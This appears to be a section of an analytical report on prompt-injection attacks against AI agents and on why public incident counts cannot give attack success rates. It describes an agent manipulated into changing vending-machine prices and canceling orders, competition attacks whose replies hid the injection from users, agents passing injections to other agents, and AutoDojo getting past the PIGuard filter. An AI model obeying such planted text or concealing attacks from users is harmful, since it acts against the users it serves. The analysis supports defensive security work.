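Developers sometimes attack their own working systems too. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red manipulated an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and canceling other customers' orders. The damage was small, but the attack worked on a machine in real use rather than in a simulation.

There is less evidence about criminals. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This shows that they are interested and willing to put in work, but not that they have used the tools to steal money.

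Lists of incidents can also include cases unrelated to prompt injection. In an article about injection, Cross mentions the theft of $40 million from Step Finance in January 2026, but adds that no AI agent was involved; the attackers had compromised executives' devices. Counting every large loss mentioned in such articles would overstate the harm prompt injection has done so far.

### Why reported incidents do not give a rate

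Incident counts can't give an attack success rate, because the total number of attempts is unknown. Nobody outside the companies that run agents can see how many planted texts the agents read and ignored, and the companies may not recognize all of them. Many successful attacks probably also go uncounted because neither the user nor the company notices them. In Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, most scenarios required the agent's reply to hide the attack from the user, and participants managed this thousands of times.

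The number of incidents that become public is roughly

$$\text{reported incidents}=\text{attempts}\times\text{ASR}\times\text{share of successes reported}$$

Suppose that ten incidents become public in a year, and that victims notice and report a tenth of successful attacks. Then there were 100 successes, which could have come from 1,000 attempts with an ASR of 10% or from a million attempts with an ASR of 0.01%. In the first case, agents would be easy to attack but few people would try. In the second, agents would resist nearly every attack.

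A rise in recorded incidents could mean that attackers have improved, that more people use agents, or that companies have become better at noticing attacks. The number of disclosures by researchers also depends on how many people are looking for flaws, so four disclosures in ten days may reflect a surge of interest in agents more than a sudden drop in their security.

Figures for the cost of incidents don't fill this gap. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million. To estimate its expected loss, a company would also need to know how likely such a breach is. The average also probably leaves out small, unreported incidents, which would make it too high for a typical successful attack.

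An incident report can still change what developers test, because one confirmed attack through a route that no benchmark covers is a good reason to add that route, however rare the attack may be. Cross also reports that, in simulated environments, OpenAI's red team got agents to pass an injection on to other agents through their messages and files. If criminals did this in practice, one successful attempt could harm many users, and a success rate that counts it once would understate the damage.

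### Whether real attackers adapt

Public evidence that criminals adapt their injections to defenses is weak. In a statement reported by The Hacker News (2025), Google said malicious actors increasingly use adaptive attacks, but it gave no data on cases. It also described these attacks as using automated red teaming to get past "the defenses being tested". That wording fits a developer's own testing better than a criminal campaign, so the statement may mix the two.

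Underhill reports that criminals are building tools, but this doesn't establish that their attacks are adaptive. The tools might try many versions of a text and keep those that work, which would be adaptive, or they might only plant the same text on thousands of pages.

The lack of public evidence also doesn't mean that criminals will keep using fixed texts. A criminal whose old text still works against a poorly protected agent has no need to write a better one, so adaptation may become common only after defenses improve. Adapting takes little effort. AutoDojo got past PIGuard in about a quarter of cases on a small model after two rounds of revision, and a criminal with an account on the targeted product could practice in private.

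Companies that operate agents could settle much of this from their own records. If they kept the planted texts that their filters caught, they could check whether the texts from one source changed after each update to a defense, and whether the new versions got further than the old ones. Those records would not include texts that evaded the filters, such as those from a successful adaptive attacker. To find these, the companies would also need to trace harmful actions, such as a payment the user disputes, back to what the agent had read before it acted.
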